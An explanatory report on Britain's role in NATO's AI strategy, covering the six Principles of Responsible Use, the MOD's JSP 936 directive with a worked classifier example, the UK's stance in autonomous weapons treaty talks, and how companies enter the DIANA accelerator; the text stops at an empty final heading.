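# The UK's role in NATO's artificial intelligence strategy and the DIANA accelerator

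## NATO's AI strategy and how Britain takes part in it

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. The United Kingdom and eleven other states founded it in 1949. Its members, called the Allies, have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The Allies keep their own armed forces and buy most of their own equipment, so NATO relies mainly on national governments to carry out its policies on military technology.

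In October 2021 the Allies' defence ministers endorsed NATO's first strategy on artificial intelligence (AI), centred on six Principles of Responsible Use. Allied leaders endorsed a revised version in July 2024. NATO has also set up two bodies to bring young technology companies into defence: the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which funds and trains start-ups, and the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in them. Britain has endorsed both versions of the strategy, applies the principles through the rules of its Ministry of Defence (MOD), hosts a DIANA regional office in London and has invested in the fund.

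NATO decides by consensus, without a vote. A text goes forward only if no Ally objects, so every government has a veto and is answerable for the result. A strategy agreed this way is a political commitment that courts do not enforce, and NATO cannot penalise an Ally that ignores it. British forces remain under the same national and international law as before.

### The 2021 strategy and its six principles

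NATO has published the 2021 strategy only as a summary, which lists four aims. The Allies want to set an example of responsible AI development and use, to adopt AI faster and make their systems work together, to protect their own AI technology and ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use of AI by other states and non-state groups. The summary does not rank responsible use above fast adoption, or the reverse.

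The six principles apply to every kind of AI application, from office software to weapons, throughout its life cycle. A hypothetical program that searches drone video for armoured vehicles can show what each principle requires.

- Lawfulness: Allies develop and use the system in accordance with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law where they apply. A commander who acts on the program's output still has to distinguish soldiers from civilians.
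- Responsibility and accountability: the people who build and use the system exercise judgment and care, and human responsibility for it is clear. If the program labels a bus as a troop carrier, somebody identifiable has to answer for what follows.
- Explainability and traceability: the system is understandable enough for those who depend on it, and reviewers can check the sources, methods and procedures behind it. NATO or the Ally concerned carries out the verification.
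- Reliability: the developer states in advance what the system is for, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness within those uses for as long as it is in service. Good results on summer footage of farmland would not establish that the program works in a city in winter.
- Governability: the system does what its designers intended, and its operators can interact with it, detect unintended consequences and switch it off if it misbehaves.
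- Bias mitigation: developers take active steps to reduce unintended bias in the application and in its data. This is the only one of the six that amounts to a promise of effort, with no stated result.

Allies treat the principles as a baseline for more detailed practice. The passages on responsibility, explainability and governability depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", but the summary contains no test of what is appropriate. None of the six principles requires a person to approve each use of force or names a type of weapon that Allies must not build.

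That looseness probably made agreement possible, but it causes a problem when two Allies fight with the same equipment. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, describes two countries operating one kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The system proposes a lethal action faster than a person can meaningfully review it, and the two governments have different thresholds for allowing it. Oktenli argues that NATO has largely solved the engineering problem of connecting machines but has no rule for whose threshold applies or who is accountable. He proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the Allies field a shared system. This would be a large concession, because governments usually keep their rules of engagement secret, even from allies. Still, the six principles are weak in that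 both countries in his example could sincerely claim to follow them all.

### What the 2024 revision changed

Allied leaders met in Washington in July 2024, about twenty months after ChatGPT's release, and NATO's public summary of its 2024 AI strategy revision accordingly opens with generative AI, defined as systems that produce text, computer code, images and sound. The summary describes early use of these technologies as vital where applicable. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) called the text relatively optimistic about generative AI and noted that it does not specify how forces should use it.

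For national governments, the revision's most consequential change may be its call for "measurable steps" to integrate AI into Allied forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process. In that process, NATO works out which forces it needs, assigns each Ally a share as capability targets, and reviews each Ally's progress. This turns AI adoption from a statement of intent into something for which Allies hold one another to account. The detailed targets are classified, so outsiders cannot check what Britain has agreed to deliver.

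Testing also became a firmer commitment. In 2021 the Allies wrote that national test centres under the future DIANA "could support" NATO's ambitions for AI. By 2024 they planned an Alliance-wide landscape for testing and evaluation that "will utilize" DIANA's network of laboratories and ranges. Those facilities are meant to determine whether an application is safe and whether it meets the Principles of Responsible Use. This will be difficult, because a laboratory can measure how often a program misses a vehicle but has no comparable way to test whether human responsibility for the program is clear.

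The 2021 summary dealt with disinformation from hostile actors who might stir up public distrust of military AI. By 2024 the Allies' concern had shifted to the use of AI to produce disinformation, and its possible effects on elections, unity among Allies and wartime morale. They also raised newer concerns about a shortage of good public training data, the energy that large models consume, accountability when people and machines work as a team, and the difficulties armed forces face when they adopt products made for civilian customers.

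The 2024 revision kept the four aims of the 2021 strategy almost word for word. It also kept the six principles, and because its summary names them without redefining them, the 2021 wording still stands. The 2021 strategy had six practical goals, called "outcomes", and the revision has nine. The 2021 summary does not list its six, so the public texts do not show exactly which of the nine are new.

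### The committee, the review board and the missing standard

The Digital Policy Committee, on which the Allies have representatives, is NATO's lead committee for AI. It sits below the North Atlantic Council, NATO's principal political body, where each Ally has a permanent representative. Britain's is Angus Lapsley, who took up the post in April 2025, according to the UK Government's *Angus Lapsley* page.

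The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which defence ministers established in October 2022, is responsible for turning the principles into practice. In its founding summary, NATO (2022) gave the board three functions: to build trust, to translate the principles into usable standards and toolkits, and to provide a forum where Allies can compare practice. Within NATO's commands and agencies, AI project teams periodically assess their own work against the principles, and they are to comply with the board's certification standard once it exists. For Allies, using the same tools is voluntary, so a British system could enter service without the board reviewing it.

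The certification standard was to be the board's main product. It would be a process standard, governing how a team develops and checks a system without setting a pass mark for the system's performance. When the board first met, in February 2023, NATO (2023) announced that the standard, due by the end of that year, would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances" for industry and institutions.

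The deadline seems to have passed without a finished standard. In February 2024, the UK Government still described the board as developing it (*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, 2024). That May, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by an adviser at NATO headquarters, listed standards and toolkits among the board's tasks but mentioned none that were finished. The timeline on NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, shows that work began in February 2023 but has no entry for its completion. The board may have finished a version for internal use, but almost three years after the due date, companies and parliamentarians still have no published NATO standard for testing whether AI is responsible.

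Each Ally nominates one member of the board, who may come from government, universities, business or civil society. In February 2023 the members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics specialists. The British government says it actively supports the board, but neither the government nor NATO appears to have published the name of the British nominee.

### Britain's part in the drafting

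The case for British influence on the strategy rests on one sentence in the UK Government's February 2024 reply to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons, which said the MOD had "played a leading role" in developing the strategy and its approach based on principles. The claim is plausible, but the government was describing its own work to a committee that had pressed it to lead in setting standards. The Allies have not published the drafts or their negotiating positions, and no other public source shows which government proposed which words.

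American influence on NATO's six AI principles is better documented. The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and Breaking Defense found that NATO's "strongly reflect" them. The 2021 summary attributes NATO's principles to "Allied approaches" and to work in international forums, and notes that some Allies already had national principles.

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) published Britain's own AI principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022, eight months after NATO's, so a finished British code could not have been the public model for the NATO text. British ideas may still have influenced it, since the MOD had set up an ethics advisory panel in 2021 that helped to develop the national principles, and officials could have shared drafts in both directions. Britain seems to have taken an active part in writing the NATO text, whose closest published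 predecessor was American.

### Whether the United States still shares the principles

The American origins matter more now that some Europeans doubt the American commitment. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), a think tank in Estonia, argued on 24 November 2026 that agreement within NATO on military AI had always depended on leadership from Washington. European governments assumed that US policy would stay within the shared principles, and that weapons bought from the United States would keep complying with them. The think tank says the second Trump administration, driven by competition with China, has "cast aside" many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. It cites a presidential memorandum calling for faster military adoption of the most advanced models, and a new Pentagon AI strategy that puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints. It concludes that European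 Allies need to be able to use AI in defence without the United States.

Other evidence supports the part about speed. According to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls on the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI. But the Allies had also agreed in 2024 to use generative AI as soon as possible, so speed alone does not set the United States apart, and the charge that it rejects constraints is more serious.

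NATO's page of 30 November 2026 is evidence against this claim. Dated six days after the think tank's paper, it still names all six principles and lists responsible use among the strategy's aims. The common text is therefore intact, but this is little evidence of how the United States is acting. Removing the principles would require the agreement of all 32 Allies, so they would remain on the page even if one government had stopped caring about them.

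The US military's ethical principles for AI are still in use as a reference for American developers. Tradewind AI, a site that supports the military's purchases of AI, offers project teams an "AI Assurance" toolkit for checking their work against the ethical principles of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The site also describes an almost identical toolkit called "Responsible AI". That description has teams address "potential risks and ethical considerations", while the "AI Assurance" description mentions only potential risks. The descriptions do not establish which toolkit came first, so they don't show whether one is a toned-down replacement for the other.

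This evidence supports a narrower claim than the Estonian one. The United States has changed its priorities and tone, but it has not publicly withdrawn from the six principles. Britain buys a great deal of American equipment, and even this change gives it less reason to assume that American systems are already in line with the principles when they arrive.

British policy combines caution about military AI with impatience to develop it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) rejects any "race to the bottom" in which states pursue capability without safeguards. It also lists as an immediate challenge the need to stop ethical questions, and the policies and processes around them, from impeding legitimate development.

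### The 24-month target

At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, Allied leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which calls for new technological products to reach the armed forces within 24 months. NATO describes the plan as a set of shared objectives and best practices that help Allies speed up national procurement, commit resources and "accept risk". The plan also envisages NATO approval standards, so that one Ally can trust a product that has passed testing elsewhere.

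Whether this fits the Principles of Responsible Use depends largely on what sort of risk the Allies have in mind. A ministry that buys from a young company before its product has a sales record accepts commercial risk, which no principle forbids. But if the ministry shortens the trials of a targeting aid to meet the deadline, it conflicts with the reliability principle. NATO's public description does not distinguish between the two cases.

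Two years may be long enough, because the plan concerns products rather than basic research, and much of the usual delay in defence procurement comes from budgets and contracts, which can be sped up without cutting safety tests. For AI, the harder problem may come after the deadline, because suppliers update models every few months and each update can change how a system behaves. The reliability principle requires testing throughout a system's life, so an Ally that stopped testing after meeting the 24-month target would breach the principle even though it had complied with the plan.

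*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council in partnership with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, gives some reason for caution. Kunertova's main concern is speed in battle, where fast and opaque systems leave more room for human error and miscalculation. In one of her future scenarios, which also bears on procurement, leaders overestimate the near-term benefits of AI, discount the long-term risks and race for advantages that turn out to be imaginary. She also recommends that NATO hide the workings of its sensitive AI from adversaries without weakening accountability inside the organisation. A hurried programme could easily hide those workings but neglect the records that traceability requires.

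The plan is harder to reconcile with the principles because the means of checking compliance have only partly kept up. The review board has no published certification standard and, under its founding instructions, must not raise "unnecessary barriers" to fast adoption. Field testing is further along. Six Allies (Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden) signed a letter of intent in June 2025 to create a network of NATO Innovation Ranges, and the Latvian range began its first test campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. Britain was not among the six, and the MOD still checks British systems and decides how much risk to accept in order to field them within two years.

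## Applying the six principles to a British military system

NATO leaves it to each Ally to turn the Principles of Responsible Use into rules that an engineer or a commander can follow. Britain has done this through the MOD's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which sets out five ethical principles for AI in defence, and a November 2024 directive, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which specifies what staff must do to meet them. A British project team therefore works to the British list and complies with NATO's only as far as the two lists overlap.

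### Five principles beside six

| NATO principle | Nearest British principle | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | None | The MOD treats the law as a foundation beneath its ethical principles |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility | Close match; the British version adds defined means of human control |
| Explainability and traceability | Understanding | Partial match; the British version stresses what each user needs to know |
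| Reliability | Reliability | Close match |
| Governability | None | Spread across responsibility, reliability and rules in JSP 936 |
| Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | The British version also covers other unintended harms, such as loss of privacy |
| None | Human-centricity | Teams weigh the effects on everyone the system touches |

The missing lawfulness principle makes little practical difference, since the same British policy commits the Ministry of Defence (MOD) to obeying national and international law. The policy makes a substantive addition with human-centricity, which the MOD applies to its own staff, civilians and even the targets of military action, though teams must also take account of military necessity. The principle can also count in favour of using AI, if a system would lead to a more ethical outcome.

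The British list falls short on governability. NATO's version includes the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, which none of the five British principles mentions. The closest rule in JSP 936 requires the MOD to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until it has been reviewed at the right level. That duty falls on an organisation, which may need days to act, whereas NATO's principle concerns what an operator can do immediately. JSP 936 describes the two sets of principles as "closely aligned", which is fair for the other subjects they share.

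### From first assessment to approval

The first part of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers uses of AI ranging from object detection in surveillance systems to language models in personnel offices. It excludes public search engines and low-risk uses of common office software. Staff have to do what the text says they "must" do, while "should" indicates good practice. Even the mandatory requirements are somewhat flexible. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because supporting tools were still in development, and tells teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

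A project team starts by seeking legal advice and assessing the ethical risks of the proposed use. It repeats the assessment whenever a change in the project alters the overall risk. The risk rating is based on the severity and likelihood of a possible harm, and it determines who has to approve the work. The organisation running the project, such as the Army, can approve work with minor or moderate risks. Major risks go to department-wide bodies such as the Investment Approvals Committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the MOD's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

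Teams rate the risk that remains once safeguards are in place and working as intended. The level of approval therefore depends on an estimate that the team has an interest in keeping low. If the team overrates its safeguards, a dangerous project could be rated too low for an outsider to question it. The directive partly offsets this by singling out AI used for "kinetic effects" (physical force) and AI in novel or contentious applications for special attention. These projects go to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the MOD's AI policy team, if their risk warrants ownership at the top of the department.

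Each main organisation within the MOD appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that its projects have proper assurance, meaning an argument, supported by evidence, for how far people can rely on a system. Every year the organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. Managers must also identify who further down the chain is responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data. When developers hand a system over to a front-line organisation, that organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk.

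To build the evidence, the team first defines the conditions in which the system is meant to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. The team sets performance targets for those conditions and shows that the system meets them, with greater confidence required where a failure would do more harm. It keeps separate data for training, testing and an independent check by another team, and records where all the data came from. Testing must cover realistic edge cases and show that the system behaves safely outside its intended conditions. After an update, the team tests old behaviour as well as new, because a retrained model can lose abilities. Once the system is in service, its users must monitor its performance and its surroundings.

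AI from outside suppliers, including those in allied countries, has to meet the same standard. Before the MOD uses foreign AI, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. The requirement is weaker when Britain supplies AI to a partner, because the officer only "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner would use it in line with that policy.

Legal review of weapons is a separate, older obligation under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. JSP 936 does not name Article 36, but it requires teams to analyse which tasks belong to people and which to the machine, partly to supply evidence for "legal reviews". Lawyers need that evidence, along with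 error rates, to judge whether a targeting system can tell soldiers from civilians. The review process may miss software that does not start out as a weapon. If a unit begins choosing targets with a program bought for surveillance, somebody has to notice that the program may now need a weapons review.

### An invented example

Suppose the Army buys a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to find vehicles in drone pictures. In a trial it processes 1,000 images, 50 of which contain a vehicle. It finds 45 of the 50, a detection rate of 90%, but also raises 40 false alarms, so only 45 of its 85 alarms (53%) are correct. In a second trial, in snow, it finds 30 of 50 vehicles, a detection rate of 60%.

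The 90% figure is the share of images containing vehicles that the classifier flags. An analyst looking at an alarm needs to know how likely it is that a vehicle is present. Only slightly more than half of the alarms were correct, and that share falls as vehicles become rarer. The classifier raised a false alarm on 40 of 950 empty images, or 4.2%. At the same rates, a batch of 10,000 images with 50 vehicles would produce 45 correct alarms and about 419 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

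Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide, because a program that never raised an alarm would score 95%, and the classifier scores only 95.5% (955 of the 1,000 images). The trial also included only 50 vehicles, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%, and the real uncertainty is greater if several pictures show the same vehicle. For snow the interval runs from about 46% to 72%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

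Under the reliability principle, the Army cannot average the two trials and approve the classifier for all weather. It can exclude snow from the approved conditions, or have the supplier retrain the classifier and then test it on snow images that were not used in training. If the Army excludes snow, the unit must watch the weather and know what to do when snow starts during a flight. Under JSP 936, the Army should also compare the classifier with existing performance. If analysts working without the classifier find 47 out of 50 vehicles, the Army would be accepting fewer detections in return for speed, and ought to decide openly whether to do so.

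Accountability requires a named person to choose the alarm threshold and accept the remaining risk, including the snow result. A lower threshold would find more vehicles but flag more empty fields, and neither the NATO nor the British principles specify the right balance. Who approves the project depends on how the classifier is used. Helping analysts decide which pictures to open first might rate as a moderate risk, while cueing a weapon would count as AI in kinetic effects. Human review of every alarm would catch many of the 40 false ones, but it would not find the five missed vehicles, or the 20 missed in snow, because no alarm would prompt anyone to look.

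Because of those misses, governability requires more than an off switch. Operators notice false alarms, but in snow they may see fewer alarms and could take that as a sign that the area is clear. To stay in control, the unit would need to check a sample of images that raised no alarm and decide in advance how many misses would make it stop using the classifier.

### How far the directive has reached

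By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated senior officers, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of their first assurance statements. The MOD described its work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills, data management and governance. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. These are self-assessments, but they are frank enough to be credible. The summary says that the senior officers do not test or certify systems, so in the invented example, the Army's officer would make sure that somebody competent had tested the classifier and would rely on that person's work.

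The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a warning that responsible AI "is not free" and that budgets have to cover training, skills and technical assurance. The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which were among the first to apply the directive, briefed the panel at that meeting.

The MOD planned to complete the second part of JSP 936, which contains guidance, in 2024. The AI Knowledge Tree, an undated discussion tool made with the MOD's science laboratory, describes the second part as an ethical risk assessment toolkit and lists it as unavailable to the public. Outsiders can therefore see who approves each level of risk, but not the detailed method teams use to rate risk. Suppliers have had more guidance since the Defence AI Centre published its AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important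 indication of how the MOD expects them to design AI and prove its quality.

### Human involvement in autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Britain does not rule out AI in weapons, but its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any that identify, select and attack targets. The UK Ministry of Defence says Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

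People can be involved by supervising the weapon live or by setting limits before it operates. In the MOD's example, a ship's defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. This example is sensible because the targets are missiles and the crew can decide when to turn the system on. However, the same wording could cover a weapon that searches a town for human targets for several hours, within limits set that morning. British policy sets no limits on area, duration or type of target that would separate the two cases, and relies on case-by-case judgement and legal review. The MOD's ethics panel, which helped write the five principles, had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

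### Britain in the treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Britain has long resisted a new binding treaty. In 2015 the Foreign Office said it saw no need for a prohibition because international humanitarian law already regulated such weapons sufficiently. The 2022 policy is softer in tone. It favours norms of use and "positive obligations", warns that definitions will be hard to agree and could become outdated, and names the CCW's expert group as Britain's main forum.

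Britain's conduct since then fits reluctance better than outright refusal. In 2023 it voted for the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which did not commit it to a treaty. In May 2025 it helped to lead a joint statement calling the CCW the best chance of progress. But Britain did not join the 42 states that declared the expert group's draft text ready for negotiation in September 2025, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36. Article 36, a critic of Britain's position, believes the May statement was meant to stop talks from moving to New York.

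The next month, the UK government told a General Assembly committee in its *Statement by the United Kingdom* (2025) that the expert group had made "significant progress", and took no position on a treaty. On 6 November 2025 the committee adopted another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolution called on the CCW to complete the draft text "with a view to future negotiations", so even a vote in favour would not have endorsed a binding treaty.

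Support for negotiations grew in 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the draft text by September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. It also placed Britain among the 26 most active countries at the March session. But Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats at the November review conference reached only a minimal consensus and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block what most members want, and the outcome alone does not show which side Britain took.

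The case for a treaty is strong on several points. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued during the conference, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The ICRC's president had called for a legally binding instrument in August, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The week before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a national policy such as Britain's, which the government can rewrite whenever it likes and other states cannot enforce. It would also add few constraints on Britain if it prohibited only weapons without meaningful human involvement, which Britain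 already says it will not build.

Britain's best counterargument is that a treaty without the main military powers would restrain only the states that least need restraining. This objection is serious, but it also applies to voluntary norms, and Britain accepts other arms treaties despite similar gaps in membership. In its October 2025 statement, it observed that Russia had stayed out of most humanitarian disarmament treaties and called its own commitment to key conventional arms treaties "steadfast". The difficulty of defining autonomy is a weaker objection now that a draft text exists, because Article 36 describes the text's core demand as "appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to Britain's own formula.

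NATO's six principles ban no type of weapon, and an Ally can support or oppose a treaty without breaching them. Article 36's list of the 42 states that were ready to negotiate includes 16 Allies, half the Alliance, though the group itself counts 14 in its text. Governments that had endorsed the same principles as Britain had therefore reached a different conclusion about the need for binding rules.

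### The Lords committee and British policy since

In *Proceed with Caution*, published in December 2023, a House of Lords committee found that the government had not lived up to its aspiration to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" and that the MOD's procurement was poorly suited to software. It recommended that Britain adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control at every stage of their life, lead international efforts to regulate them and work for a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, by the campaign group Article 36, reports that the group's director gave the committee a single recommendation, that Britain back the 2023 General Assembly resolution, and Britain later did so.

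The government accepted much of the committee's reasoning in February 2024 but declined to adopt a definition. It restated its commitment to human political control of nuclear weapons. In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, it also promised to work with allies on norms and standards, and on holding those who misuse military AI to account. JSP 936, published nine months later, goes some way towards meeting the committee's concern about human control. It includes a working description of an "autonomous system" as one that can choose its own course of action towards goals that people have set, but this description guides project teams and does not identify weapons that Britain would refuse to use.

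The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 gave AI a larger place in British plans. Its "NATO first" policy puts the Alliance's needs at the centre of British force design, and it promised a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors and weapons by 2027. A British program could then feed targets to an allied weapon, or an allied program to a British one, so the uneven rules in JSP 936 for imported and exported AI matter more.

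The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) is the newest policy and is more urgent still. In this letter of 10 June 2026, the defence secretary and senior officials told staff that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries or lose its operational advantage. They announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and promised a new strategic approach to AI. Only one of the letter's 22 actions concerns the MOD's legal and ethical framework, which the MOD undertakes to "develop". Another is to work with the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, on ways to evaluate any model quickly. If that work succeeds, it would ease the conflict between speed and testing.

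One of the taskforce's four priorities is swarms of uncrewed systems. A single operator cannot consider every decision made by dozens of drones, so people will probably be involved mainly by setting the drones' limits in advance. The 2022 policy allows that, and JSP 936 requires the team to record where people exercise control and who is responsible for the result.

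## Taking a company through DIANA in London

The MOD's AI rules apply once a British team has a system to develop or buy. DIANA starts earlier, with companies that may never have dealt with an armed force. It finds them through public competitions, pays and trains the winners, and helps Allies buy what they make. Britain hosts DIANA's European office and one of its 16 active accelerator sites, both in west London. British laboratories and ranges also belong to DIANA's network of test centres.

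### The office, the accelerator site and the test centres

DIANA's European office opened in March 2023 at Imperial College London's Innovation Hub in White City. Britain hosts it in partnership with Estonia. At the opening, NATO announced a supporting hub in Tallinn and a North American office in Canada.

British officials have used two names for the London office. The UK government's *First NATO defence innovation HQ opens in London* uses "HQ" in its headline and "Regional Office" in its first sentence. A government notice of January 2025 called it the headquarters, while the accelerator's guidance page, updated a year later, calls it the regional office. "Regional office" fits the formal structure better, because NATO describes DIANA's staff as working from three offices in Europe and North America. But DIANA's head works in London, according to NATO's vacancy notice *Managing Director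 DIANA*, which may explain why "headquarters" has stayed in use.

DIANA is a subsidiary body of NATO. According to the US Department of Defense, its board has one member from each Ally and approves its strategic direction, so hosting the office gives Britain no extra seat. An executive team runs the programmes, but DIANA has had no permanent head since mid-2025 and has doubled its intake and redesigned its programme under temporary leaders. *NATO tech accelerator hires new interim managing director amid shakeup* (Sraders, 2025) reported the "quiet departure" of Deeph Chana, who had led DIANA since 2023, and the arrival of James Appathurai, a senior NATO official, as interim head. Jyoti Hirani-Driver, previously the chief operating officer, had taken over as acting managing director by April 2026. Applications for the permanent post closed on 17 August, but she was still acting managing director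 when DIANA signed an agreement with Ukraine on 29 October, according to *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

The accelerator site is next to the DIANA office but operates separately. UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), the MOD body that absorbed the Defence and Security Accelerator, leads it. The Janus consortium delivers the training. Its members are UKDI; IoT Tribe, which runs accelerators for technology companies; the investor Atmos Ventures; and SETsquared, a partnership of six universities. The UK government's *NATO DIANA UK accelerator* states that the MOD has funded the delivery partner. Neither that page nor the 2023 announcement states who pays for the DIANA office.

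British test centres belong to a network of more than 200 across the Alliance, open to companies from every DIANA site, so a company training in London might test its product in Norway.

### Getting in

Suppose the company behind the vehicle classifier in the earlier example wants to join DIANA. To be eligible for the 2027 intake, it must have its headquarters and main place of business in a NATO country, and nationals of NATO countries must control it and own a majority of it, according to EnSpire Oxford's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort*. A British start-up that sold most of its shares to investors outside the Alliance would be ineligible. Universities and non-profit groups cannot apply either.

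The product must also have reached at least technology readiness level (TRL) 4, roughly the point at which a technology works in a laboratory. The scale runs from 1, a basic idea, to 9, something proven in use. DIANA used to consider less mature ideas if they were potentially disruptive, but no longer does. It has also widened its original focus on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, to include "defence-first" products.

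A company can take part in the annual programme only once, though rejected applicants can apply again. If the classifier company joins too early, at TRL 4, it may spend its only turn fixing the product and have little to show a military customer at the end.

Each year DIANA publishes a set of problems, called challenges, based on the priorities of NATO and its members, technology trends and market potential. It set ten for the 2026 intake and cut the list to six for 2027 (NATO DIANA, 2026). The six include autonomy for uncrewed systems and data processing for surveillance, where the classifier would fit best.

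Selection has three steps, as NATO DIANA describes it:

1. Evaluators score a short proposal on its fit with the challenge, validity, feasibility, dual-use potential and coherence.
2. Companies that pass go through to an assessment of a longer proposal, which adds novelty, military relevance and impact, commercial prospects and the company's resources.
3. The remaining companies present to an online panel made up of a DIANA challenge manager and technical, military and commercial experts, who apply the same criteria as in the second step.

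None of the published criteria names NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use. An evaluator could ask about the classifier's false alarms under "feasibility" or "validity", but the criteria do not require the company to supply error rates or explain where its training images came from. NATO DIANA's earlier *2024 DIANA Challenge Programme* (2024) came a little closer to the principles. It said that "principles of responsible technology development and innovation" would guide the organisation, and it called for sensing products that balanced security with privacy and human rights. But it did not name the six principles or make them a condition of entry.

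### Six months of training and a second selection

A successful company signs an agreement with DIANA and receives €100,000. NATO DIANA's *DIANA Accelerator Programme* explains that the company gets the whole sum before training starts and uses it to develop its product for six months. The money also has to cover travel. DIANA takes no shares, and the company keeps its intellectual property.

DIANA assigns each company to an accelerator site. Companies do not have to relocate, but may have to travel up to six times to the site or other DIANA events. In London, Janus offers workshops, lectures and mentoring on how to sell to defence and civilian customers. Much of this covers how procurement works and whom to approach, which may be more useful than the grant to engineers who have never met a military buyer.

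Companies can also use the test centres during the programme, but they have to compete for any extra money for testing. Our classifier company might have access to a suitable range in winter but not enough money for a proper trial in snow.

The October 2026 agreement with Ukraine may add harder testing. NATO (2026) presented the memorandum as a way to develop and test technologies together. It is DIANA's first such agreement with a partner country, a non-member that works with NATO. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026) says that joint projects will receive additional funding, but does not give a sum. It also says that Ukrainian combat experience should influence DIANA's competitions and the testing of products, including in Ukraine. A test there could expose a radio or a drone to jamming that is hard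 to reproduce on a peacetime range. But the ministry writes mainly about opportunities for Ukrainian developers, so it is unclear how easily a company training in London could arrange such a test. Ukrainian-owned companies do not meet the ownership rule for the 2027 intake.

Near the end of the six months, DIANA chooses a few companies for the Mission Track, a further five to seven months of help with winning military customers and investment. It looks for "strong defence pull", which in practice means armed forces already want the product. In 2026 it admitted five companies in June, because it judged them most likely to benefit from immediate help, and ten more in August.

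### The 2026 intake in numbers

DSEI Gateway's *NATO DIANA downselects record number of companies for 2026* (2025) reported 3,680 applicants for 150 places. In September 2026, NATO DIANA (2026) confirmed all 15 companies in the Mission Track group, each receiving €300,000.

| Stage | Companies | Share of applicants | Funding from DIANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 3,680 | 100% | None |
| Joined the programme | 150 | 4.1% | €100,000 each, €15 million in total |
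| Joined the Mission Track | 15 | 0.4% | Another €300,000 each, €4.5 million in total |

Most companies do not pass the first selection, which removed 3,530 of them. The second removed nine in ten of those left, but companies outside the Mission Track remain "DIANA innovators" and can still win contracts through DIANA.

The two grants total €19.5 million, or about €5,300 per applicant. That would pay an engineer who costs €100,000 a year for less than three weeks. Companies that applied only for the money would therefore lose money on average if their proposals took longer than that to write. Access to military customers is the stronger reason to apply, and the programme has to be judged largely on whether it provides that.

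### How British companies fared

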